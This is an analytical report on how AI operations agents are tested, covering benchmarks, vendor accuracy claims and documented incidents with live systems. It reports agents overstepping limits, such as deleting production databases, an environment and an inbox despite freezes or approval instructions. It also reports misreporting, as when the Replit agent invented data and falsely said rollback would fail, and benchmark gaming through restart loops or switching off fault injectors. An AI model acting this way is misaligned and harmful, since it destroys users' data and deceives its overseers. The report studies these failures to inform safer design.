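A team that has seen an alert only a few times has too little data of its own to judge an agent, so it has to rely on tests that other people ran. Where a test took place largely determines what it can establish, and Zhao and colleagues use this to sort the evidence for operations agents into five grades.

| Grade | What the developers did | What the result can establish | What it leaves open |
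|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Described a design | That someone could build it | Whether it works |
| E1 | Ran the agent on a constructed test, often with faults they injected themselves | Which of several agents does best on the same test | How it copes with faults that nobody planned |
| E2 | Replayed past incidents from a real company | Accuracy on a realistic mix of faults | How it does without hindsight |
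| E3 | Put it to work, or had engineers try it | That people use it | Whether incidents went any better |
| E4 | Compared outcomes in production, counting both recoveries and harm | Whether outcomes improved | Whether the result holds for other actions and services |

Tests that replay past incidents benefit from hindsight, because somebody has already decided that each incident was real and saved the records that seemed to matter. An agent that gets a live alert has to judge whether the incident is real and find the relevant records itself.

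The grades rank evidence, not agents, so a controlled comparison would be E4 evidence even if it found that an agent made outages longer. Each grade covers only the part of a system that the developers tested. RCACopilot, for example, gathers diagnostic data and has a language model name the cause. The collector has worked in production, but the evidence for the model's diagnoses is E2 if the developers tested them only on past incidents.

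Zhao and colleagues applied the grades to 22 language-model systems from the research literature. Fourteen are copilots, and six investigate but can't change anything. The other two, Nissist and STRATUS, can make changes by themselves within narrow limits, but neither has E4 evidence. Nissist follows troubleshooting guides and carries out the steps its tools support. Its developers tried it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS can undo its own repairs, but its developers tested it only on E1 suites.

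Twelve of the 22 audited systems have some E3 evidence, mostly about advice or investigation. None carries out a change after a person approves it, as Azure SRE Agent does in review mode. The audit covers none of the commercial products described so far, so it can't establish how good they are.

The only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found is for Narya, an earlier system that predicts problems with virtual machines and acts to prevent them. Its developers were able to measure its results in production over fifteen months because Narya chooses from a short list of actions and its successes are easy to count. An agent that can investigate anything is much harder to test this way.

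### Test suites with injected faults

Most published scores are E1, from tests in which researchers run a small online shop or booking site on Kubernetes, send it simulated customers and break something on purpose. They know what they broke, so they can grade the agent's answer.

The AIOpsLab benchmark, from 2025, has separate tasks for detecting a failure, locating it, finding its cause and repairing it. In March 2026 Yang and colleagues reported that AOI, their agent with separate readers and writers, solved 66.3% of the benchmark's 86 tasks, against 41.9% for the best earlier system. AOI's score is best-of-five, meaning that a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. An agent with a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt would score about 67% on this measure. An on-call engineer gets only one answer, and would need a way to tell which of five was right.

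Success rates are lower when agents get only one attempt. On 63 tasks that Yang and colleagues had kept out of training, a small model they trained for the purpose solved 27 (42.9%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 26 (41.3%).

ITBench covers cloud costs and compliance as well as outages. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that a loop restarting programs over and over can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, because a restart clears the alert, as it did for the payment service. An agent could score 44% this way without diagnosing anything. In ITBench and AIOpsLab, an agent can also find the software that injects the faults and switch it off.

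Clark and colleagues built SREGym to avoid these problems, so they had some reason to stress them. SREGym has 90 test problems, including faulty disks and failures with two causes. A language model grades each diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what is wrong and how far the damage extends. A diagnosis needs at least seven ninths of the marks to pass. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, a human expert agreed with the grader on 95. Ordinary code checks whether each repair removed the fault and left the system healthy.

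Each agent attempted every problem three times in a quiet system and three times with "noise", meaning brief, unrelated disturbances such as a program that crashes and recovers. "Both" in the table means the agent got the diagnosis and the repair right in the same run.

| Agent and model | Diagnosis, quiet | Repair, quiet | Both, quiet | Diagnosis, noise | Both, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 62.6% | 53.7% |
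| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 59.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 38.1% | 26.7% |

The grader was also Claude Sonnet 4.6, which might favour answers written in its own style. However, STRATUS, which Clark and several colleagues helped to build, did not come first overall. Newer models may well score higher.

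Claude Code repaired the system in 75.6% of the quiet runs, but it both repaired the system and diagnosed the fault correctly in only 60.7%. About one successful repair in five therefore followed a wrong diagnosis. In some of these runs the agent applied the usual remedy for a familiar symptom, and in others it saw that the failure persisted and tried something else. Such repairs are still useful, but a team that copied the wrong diagnosis into its notes would mislead the agent in later runs.

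Noise lowered every agent's diagnosis score. Clark and colleagues found that all of the agents pursued the first plausible anomaly, and in several runs an agent found evidence of the real cause but set it aside because it didn't fit.

The scores also depend heavily on which problems the suite contains. STRATUS with Sonnet got both parts right in 63.7% of quiet runs on the 34 problems copied from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but in only 17.9% on the 13 problems of kinds not found in either suite. In one of those 13, a disk returned occasional read errors. In every run, STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application and did not propose checking the disk.

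Thirteen problems are too few for fine comparisons, though. Claude Code's score on them rose from 28.2% (11 of 39 runs) in the quiet system to 48.7% (19 of 39) with noise. Noise seems unlikely to help an agent, so chance could easily account for differences of this size.

### Sixty faults in an hour

Agents in these suites are told that something is wrong and given one problem to solve. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the job that vendors call always-on. Its software starts the agent every two minutes and lets it run for at most 110 seconds. Each run is a new process, but the agent keeps a private workspace for notes between runs.

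About 60 faults arrive during the first hour, faster and faster, and half an hour without new ones follows. Each fault lasts four to twelve minutes before the test software removes it. On average about six are active at once, and the agent has to work out from the alerts which symptoms belong together. The score is

100 × (1 − d/2) × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc)/3

Here a is 1 if the agent assigned a fault's alerts to the right incident, b is 1 if it named the exact service and thing at fault, such as a setting or a release, and c is 1 if it repaired the fault in time. If the agent attempted a forbidden operation, d is 1, which halves the score. An agent that diagnosed every fault but repaired none would score 67.

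The best of ten methods scored 41.3. It groups the alerts with fixed rules and calls a model once per start to diagnose and plan. A rule-based runbook with no language model came second with 33.5. Claude Code and Codex, which could call tools freely, scored between 8 and 20 depending on the model.

No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. Only the leading method took any fault from alert to repair, which it did three times in its runs with two different models.

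Some of this comes from the design of the test. The fastest method had a median repair time of almost seven minutes, so many faults were gone before a repair could count. An agent that gets less than two minutes at a time also can't investigate for long. Each run had a budget of under $8, and Tian and colleagues say they made the schedule heavier than a typical hour in production. One simple agent handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish when there were five in a run, 6.7% when there were ten, and none in the full test. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, but crowding probably explains much of the drop.

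Two agents faced the same kind of fault, a release that pointed to a broken program image, which a rollback fixes. The leading method rolled the service back within about three minutes. Claude Code identified the right service, but first tried two configuration changes that did nothing and a patch that the test's safety rules rejected. It tried the rollback two minutes before the fault expired, too late for it to take effect.

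Tian and colleagues also measured harm to customers by comparing failed and slow requests with a run in which nobody intervened. One method, using Kimi K2.5, caused about 1.5 times as much harm as doing nothing. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same method did slightly better than doing nothing. The rule-based runbook had the second-best diagnosis score but still left customers 11% worse off. Each figure averages runs on only three applications, so I wouldn't rank the methods by them. But they do mean that a buyer can learn little from a good diagnosis score about whether customers will notice an improvement.

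### Correlation and cause

In the QCon London talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, described using language models in real incidents. Palcuie rates them as superhuman at reading logs and traces, but says they still struggle to tell causation from correlation when looking for a root cause and can't yet replace human judgment.

An agent could easily make this mistake with the payment service. Retries from the checkout page make traffic and latency rise together. The agent can read every graph in seconds, so it will find the match at once, and may conclude that the shop has too many customers and needs more servers. But memory had been climbing since the 09:00 release, hours before traffic changed, so extra customers did not start the problem. Adding servers would seem to work at first, but the new ones run the same release, so their caches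 would fill up too.

SREGym has a harder version. Clark and colleagues set one program to give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times, then put the site under heavy load and briefly slowed its processors. Requests timed out, the retries added load, and the site stayed overloaded after the processors had recovered. The agents reliably found the retry settings, but they did not identify the second cause in any run on problems of this type. That cause was a shortage of capacity, which turned a brief slowdown into a lasting one.

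*ORCA-Bench* tests models on 1,079 incidents in a system of 19 services. It reports that the best models find the root cause 25% of the time, and that models name an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. Traversal, which built the test with researchers at Cornell Tech and Columbia University, is a vendor that gains if general-purpose models look weak.

Palcuie doesn't count right and wrong answers, but Palcuie's employer sells the model, and the account matches what Clark and colleagues saw when agents settled on the first plausible anomaly. Palcuie also discusses how to use AI in on-call work without eroding engineers' expertise. That expertise matters for accuracy, since an engineer who no longer practises telling causes from coincidences is less likely to catch an agent that confuses them.

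### What companies report

ResolveAI has published more about its testing than most. In November 2026 it introduced SRE-1, a fairly small model trained to investigate production alerts, with rewards for successful investigations. It tested the model on 49 difficult incidents from real production systems, running each five times. According to the announcement in Business News This Week, the share of runs that passed rose from 6.9% (17 of 245) before training to 38.8% (95 of 245) after it, with the same incidents and tools.

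The comparison is a fair test of whether training helped, but it is less informative about how often the agent is right, partly because five runs on one incident are not five independent incidents. If the runs always agreed, the effective sample would be 49, and the true rate could be between about 25% and 52%. ResolveAI also says that five investigations combined match the strongest frontier model it tested, at a lower cost, but it gives no pass rate for either. It does not say in the announcement whether the 49 incidents came from companies whose data it had used in training.

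A second test covered the whole product. ResolveAI says it solved about twice as many of 178 production alerts with verified root causes as general-purpose coding agents did, which could mean 80% against 40% or 20% against 10%. In the same announcement, the company says customers report "up to 95%" root-cause accuracy, which by its wording is the highest figure, not the average.

AWS's best-known number has a similar origin. AWS writes that preview customers and partners "report" up to 75% faster recovery, 80% faster investigations and 94% root-cause accuracy, and the "up to" may apply to all three. People tend to drop such qualifications when they repeat the numbers. For example, InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* quotes a developer who called the early figures compelling and gave the 94% without mentioning that it came from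 customers.

Figures for individual customers are lower or narrower. In a statement that AWS published, Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, puts the agent's accuracy at 84% and says it is improving every month. AWS says Western Governors University recovered 77% faster, but that figure compares a single 28-minute investigation with "an estimated two hours" without the agent, an estimate that can't be verified.

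Microsoft reports how much work its agents do, but not how accurately they do it. It runs more than 1,300 agents on its own services, and says they have mitigated over 35,000 incidents and saved over 20,000 engineering hours. That is about 27 incidents per agent and 34 minutes saved per incident. Both figures are believable, but the incident total can include repairs that don't hold. The payment alert that kept returning, for example, would be counted each time it was mitigated.

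| Claim | Compared with | What counts as correct | Harm from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResolveAI, 38.8% per investigation | The same model before training | A "pass", not defined | Not reported |
| AWS, 94% root-cause accuracy | Nothing | Not stated | Not reported |
| Microsoft, 35,000 incidents and 20,000 hours | Nothing | "Mitigated", not defined | Not reported |

The definition of "correct" can change a score more than the choice of model does. OpenRCA 2.0, a test of 500 recorded failures, grades the same answers in three ways. Zhao and colleagues report that agents named the right service in 76.0% of cases, also had a verifiable chain of causes in 61.5%, and found the complete set of root causes in only 20.7%. For the slow checkouts, the answer "the payment service" would pass the easiest of the three, but an engineer would still have to find the release.

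Some vendors define correctness carefully. Datadog, a monitoring company, had engineers from hundreds of its teams label real incidents with their causes. It gives the archived records to its agent and has a model score the agent's conclusions. Datadog adjusts the scores to agree with human judgments. This is E2 evidence in Zhao and colleagues' terms, and it would let Datadog notice if a new version of the agent got worse.

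The comparison group should be the easiest gap to fill, because the dispatcher is ordinary code. It could randomly send half the alerts to the agent first and half straight to an engineer, then record for each group how long recovery took, whether the alert came back within a week and whether anybody had to reverse a change. A few months of this would give a large company E4 evidence about its own systems. A company that wanted to protect its most serious alerts could leave them out, but it would then learn nothing about them.

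### How many wrong diagnoses a week

Ecolab, an early customer of Azure SRE Agent, used to get 30 to 40 performance alerts a day, according to Microsoft. At 40 a day, or 280 a week, if an agent investigated each alert separately and an engineer read every diagnosis, the engineer would read 280 × (1 − accuracy) wrong diagnoses a week.

| Accuracy | Where the figure comes from | Wrong diagnoses a week |
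|---|---|---|
| 94% | AWS's preview customers | 17 |
| 84% | Audible | 45 |
| 72.6% | Claude Code on SREGym, quiet system | 77 |
| 38.8% | One SRE-1 investigation on hard incidents | 171 |
| 25% | Best models on ORCA-bench | 210 |

None of these figures comes from Ecolab, and those in the bottom rows are too low for ordinary alerts, because the researchers and ResolveAI chose difficult incidents. The high and low figures can describe the same agent. If 28 of the 280 alerts are hard, and the agent gets 38.8% of those and 99% of the 252 familiar ones right, it makes about 17 mistakes on the hard alerts and two or three on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 93%, which a company could truthfully advertise even though the agent fails on most of the incidents people want help with.

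At 94% accuracy, 17 of the 280 diagnoses a week are wrong, and nothing shows the engineer which ones. Checking each diagnosis for five minutes would take more than 23 hours a week. Checking only the ones that look doubtful is quicker, but it would miss a wrong diagnosis that fits the graphs, like the one about too many customers.

If the agent closed 80% of alerts itself, as ResolveAI claims its agent does, an engineer would see only 56 of the 280. If mistakes were spread evenly, about three of those 56 would have a wrong diagnosis. Another 13 or so wrong diagnoses would be among the 224 alerts that the agent closed without an engineer's review. Some would come to light when the alert fired again. A team could look for the others by checking 20 randomly chosen closed alerts a week, and would find at least one wrong diagnosis about 70% of the time. A supervisor who samples closed security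 alerts would find mistakes much less often, because missed attacks may be only one in a thousand.

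## Recorded failures of agents with access to live systems

Vendors that publish accuracy figures for operations agents don't report how much harm the wrong answers caused. Most public evidence of harm comes from single incidents that became known because a customer complained or an employee talked to a journalist. In each of the four best-documented incidents, a person started the agent, and three of the four involved coding agents. These incidents therefore reveal little about always-on designs, but they do show what an agent can do with the kind of credentials an operations agent may hold.

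### The interruption of AWS Cost Explorer

AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, failed in one region in mainland China in mid-December 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. One of the four said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Reuters summary in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*.

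Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error", a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on). It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It calls the event brief but gives no duration, and its statement does not address whether Kiro deleted anything.

The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests, since the newspaper's sources also described too much access. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had an operator's permissions and that no second person had to review their changes. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but would probably have hesitated to choose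 that repair for a service that customers were using. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so it evidently thought that a second person would help.

The agent had a finite task, to resolve one issue. Neither side has published whether it also had a step or time limit. The interruption lasted 13 hours, but the deletion itself may have taken a minute. A time limit could even have made things worse. For example, an agent limited to 20 minutes could delete an environment that takes 30 minutes to rebuild, then stop before the replacement is ready.

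The Financial Times also reported a second outage, linked to another coding tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and no public evidence shows which account is correct.

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of the checkout. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that internal documents linked the problems to Amazon's own AI tools before somebody deleted the reference. Amazon described its review of the website's availability as "part of normal business", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. A link to AI tools could mean that an agent changed a live system, or that a model wrote faulty code which a person then released, so the report is hard to use as evidence of agent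 failure.

### A deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent over a week testing Replit's agent, which builds applications from users' descriptions. On the eighth day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports, according to TechTarget. The agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred changes to the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without his approval. Fortune (2025) reconstructed the events from his posts.

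The software evidently did not enforce the freeze, because the agent could still send the command. According to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production at the time. Any agent that could write test data could therefore delete live data. Lemkin was present throughout, answering and correcting the agent, but this did not prevent the deletion.

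The agent then wrongly reported that rolling the database back to an earlier version would not work. Lemkin tried it and recovered the data. SaaStr later pointed out that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. In an outage, this kind of error can do more harm than the deletion, because an engineer who believes the data is gone may spend the night rebuilding it by hand when a restore would have taken minutes.

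The developer and the operator largely agree about this incident. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, and promised better rollbacks and a planning-only mode for the agent. Lemkin told Fortune that these were good steps but that much work remained. He said the application was only a demonstration, but estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

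### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. It kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. On Friday 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, lost that database to Cursor, a coding tool, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

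1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, and ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It chose to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the disk on which a database sits.
3. It searched for a token (a password that programs use) and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web addresses.
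4. It sent Railway one request with that token. Railway deleted the production volume, along with the backups stored inside it.

The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have stopped the run in time. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the data from payments, calendars and emails.

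Railway's side comes from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an article on the company's blog.

| Question | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have had less power? | No, every token can do everything | Yes, narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one did not make the choice clear |
| Were there usable backups? | The latest was three months old | Railway also keeps backups at another site, and it recovered all the data |
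| Should the request have gone through? | No, Railway should have demanded a confirmation that an agent cannot give | The API ran the command as it always had, and a deletion is now reversible for 48 hours |

Crane published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, before Railway had recovered the data, so his description of the loss was fair at the time. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had also made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

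Railway had known about the weakness. Eleven days before the PocketOS case, another customer had lost a volume and asked for help in the forum thread *Postgres volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. The documentation said the same. Railway fixed this after the PocketOS case, and *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) lists "an overeager agent" among the things the change protects against.

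If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until Monday morning, the 48-hour recovery window will have closed on Sunday afternoon. PocketOS would have noticed in time because its customers needed the data on Saturday, but a company that lost a volume of old backups might not notice for weeks.

Crane relies heavily on the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of what went wrong. The model wrote it afterwards in answer to an angry question, and a model can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it matches what led to the earlier command. One rule it quoted was about destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and did not mention databases. The record of the agent's requests is better evidence. Crane's practical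 conclusion doesn't depend on the confession. He argues that a rule in a prompt is only advice, and that enforcement has to be built into the token and the service that receives the command.

### Advice that an engineer followed at Meta

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its advice there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw Meta's incident report. The colleague followed the advice, and for almost two hours engineers could access internal data about employees and users that they had no permission to see, as Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) recounts. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

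Meta confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data. A spokesperson quoted by Futurism stressed that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". A footer marked the reply as a bot's, and the colleague knew that. On Meta's account, the fault therefore lies with an engineer who acted without further checks. An employee told The Information that other security problems had made the incident worse. If so, that partly supports Meta, since one person's mistake should not expose that much data.

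The two accounts differ on whether posting a reply counts as an action. Azure SRE Agent's review mode treats messages much as Meta does, since it asks before a restart but not before an email. An agent that can only read the systems it investigates can only give advice. The Kiro team's on-call engineer answered a 2:46 a.m. diagnosis with one sentence. If that diagnosis had been wrong, a person with full permissions would have carried out the mistake, and no limit on the agent's access would have prevented it. The Kiro team links each claim to the query behind it, which helps only if the engineer opens the links.

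This makes the Meta case more relevant to operations agents than the two database deletions, although it caused far less visible damage. The harm came after an ordinary bounded run, in which the agent received a question, answered it and stopped.

### The thin record on standing agents

The public complaint closest to an operations agent's daily work is *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a thread on Railway's forum. The customer johanstivenrengifo reports asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. By this account, the agent deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 MB of backups from a production system, and set up an empty one instead. Nobody from Railway replied in the thread, which the customer marked as solved, so the account is unconfirmed. Abdelwahab writes that the built-in agent prepares every destructive operation for the user to review before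 it runs. Both accounts could be true if the customer approved a list of changes without noticing the deletion.

A person started this agent too. None of the destructive incidents described here began with an alert or a schedule.

Bounded, alert-driven agents may have no public cases because they are safer, but a better supported explanation is that their developers have mostly kept them from deleting things, through read-only accounts at Kiro and blocked deletions in Amazon's and Microsoft's products. Companies may also not publish such failures. Lemkin and Crane were customers who had a complaint and an audience for it, whereas an operations team that loses a database to its own agent writes an internal postmortem. The absence of public cases is therefore weak evidence of safety.

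The two groups also use some of the same software. The Kiro triage team runs a version of the tool that the Financial Times blames for the Cost Explorer interruption, but its version lacks the operator's permissions that the tool reportedly had in that incident. Cursor's agent deleted the PocketOS database, and LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for releasing software features gradually, uses three Cursor agents to handle monitoring alerts and failed releases. Each agent has a narrow job, and they pass work to one another through Jira, a ticket system. LaunchDarkly's engineers write that the trick was keeping the agents from "confidently doing the wrong thing".

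At PocketOS, a person was there to raise the alarm within ten minutes. An alert-driven agent with a similar token could respond to damage it had caused without knowing that it had caused it. Suppose an alert at three in the morning starts a run that deletes the production volume and reports that it has fixed the mismatch. Within a minute, the application cannot reach its database and monitoring raises several new alerts. The dispatcher starts a new run for each alert, or one run if it groups them, with the same token and no history. Unless the first run's actions were logged and the new run reads the log, it may conclude that somebody forgot to create the database. Creating an empty one would clear the alerts and could make the loss harder to notice.

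### Kiro's lessons, and errors that outlive a run

Somarouthu counts hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs of the Kiro triage team's agent. The team recorded one failure in the lessons that every session of the agent reads. At one point, the software that captures lessons accepted any pending text, so it stored raw ticket comments as lessons and later sessions read them. The team has since fixed the software. In a separate failure, an outdated line in a document spread into several tickets. Each ticket has its own session, so the sessions presumably picked up the error from the shared document rather than from each other's conversations.

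Somarouthu's team did not have to suffer an outage for this to matter. Suppose an engineer writes on a ticket, "Ignore this, we are load testing until five." The comment is correct and useful that afternoon. As a lesson it could do the following:

1. On Tuesday the session ends on time with the right diagnosis, and the comment goes into the store.
2. On Thursday a session on a different ticket reads the lesson and mistakes a real slowdown for a load test. It also ends on time.
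3. The ticket closes, and the system condenses it into the archive that new sessions search first.
4. On Monday an engineer finds the lesson and deletes it. The archive still contains Thursday's load test, which never happened.

As with the note about the export folder, every run ended normally. The error persisted because it was in the records, which last as long as the dispatcher does.

How far such an error spreads depends on how many new wrong records each wrong record leads to before somebody removes it. Call this number r:

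r = n × m × w

Here n is the number of sessions that read the record, m is the share of them that it misleads, and w is the share of misled sessions that leave a wrong record of their own. If r is below 1, the expected number of wrong records, counting the first, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

In an invented example, if 200 sessions read a bad lesson, 1% of them are misled and 40% of those pass the error on, then r is 0.8 and there are five wrong records in total. If the lesson stays in the store twice as long, r is 1.6, and the number of wrong records keeps growing until someone intervenes. The formula is crude because it treats all records alike, although every session reads a lesson and only some find an archived ticket. It does not include the length of a run, so a limit of 40 steps would not change the result.

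Lowering n or w should help. Microsoft's phishing lessons apply only to emails that match them, so n is much smaller than at Kiro. An expiry date also reduces n, and would have suited the load test well. Having a person review archived tickets reduces w. To remove the error afterwards, the system would also have to record which lessons each session used. The engineer who deletes the lesson on Monday could then list the sessions that read it and check Thursday's ticket. Few of the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed could roll back their memory at all.

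The Kiro agent also corrects the document that misled it, so that new sessions don't read the same outdated line. If the correction is wrong, it misleads the engineers who use the document as well. Mistakes in the agent's memory could also become more harmful. According to Somarouthu, the agent increasingly drafts repairs, such as code changes and new alarm thresholds, which a person must review before they take effect. The reviewer sees the proposed threshold but not necessarily the lesson that led the agent to propose it.

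### Five causes, and what a bounded run would have changed

Most of these incidents have more than one cause, so the same case can appear in several rows.

| Cause | Where it appeared | Would a bounded run have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Too much access | Cost Explorer, Replit, PocketOS | No, because a few commands were enough |
| Missing approval | Cost Explorer, Replit, PocketOS, Meta | No, unless the run has to stop and wait for a person |
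| Wrong diagnosis | PocketOS, Meta, Replit's advice on rollback | No, because the wrong answer was what ended the work or shaped it |
| Bad memory | Kiro's lessons | No, because the next run reads the same records |
| No stopping condition | The OpenClaw agents that left scripts and a cron job running | Only if the limit also covers what a run leaves behind |

The table lists access first because it came first in time. Zhao and colleagues' test for a root cause is the earliest condition an operator could have acted on. In these incidents, it was the token at PocketOS, the shared database at Replit and the role for Cost Explorer. By this test, Amazon is right to name misconfigured access. But this doesn't support Amazon's claim that the cause was "not AI", because an incident can have several causes, and the agent's choice of repair was a later cause of this one.

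After these failures, Replit separated its databases, Railway made deletions reversible and Amazon required peer review. None of the three companies listed a limit on how long an agent may run among its safeguards.

Approval is more complicated, because a person had asked for it in the Replit case. Similarly, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm with her before acting, but it deleted her entire inbox, according to TechCrunch's *Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents*. In both cases the instruction was apparently only text in the conversation, which the model may not follow and the software may drop when it condenses a long history. Code that pauses the run until a person replies avoids this weakness.

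If the agent deleted the inbox messages in batches, a cap of 20 deletions per run would have saved most of them. Such a cap doesn't protect a database, because a single deletion can remove everything. A delay, such as Railway's 48 hours, works better for databases.

Of the causes of these failures, wrong diagnosis is the one that limits on a run could make worse. The PocketOS agent never checked whether staging and production shared the volume, according to its own later account, which may be unreliable. One more read request might have settled it. A tight step limit leaves less room for such checks, and an agent close to its limit may well skip them. A strict limit on changes and a generous limit on reads would make more sense.

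Bounded runs are meant to fix the lack of a stopping condition, which caused none of the destructive incidents. The scripts and cron job that the OpenClaw agents left running did not destroy data, and most of the silent failures in Wu's assistant came from jobs that ended.

Bounded runs may still reduce destructive incidents, because a model that takes fewer steps has fewer chances to choose a harmful one. If one step in 100,000 is destructive, a persistent loop that takes a step every minute would take 525,600 steps a year, about five of them destructive. A team that runs ten investigations a month, at 40 steps each, would use 4,800 steps a year and average one destructive step about every 20 years. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of bounded runs, since most of the loop's steps would find nothing wrong and give the model little reason to change anything. The advantage also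 disappears at high volume. At 100 investigations a day, the bounded agent would take about 1.5 million steps a year, almost three times as many as the loop, all on systems that already have a problem.
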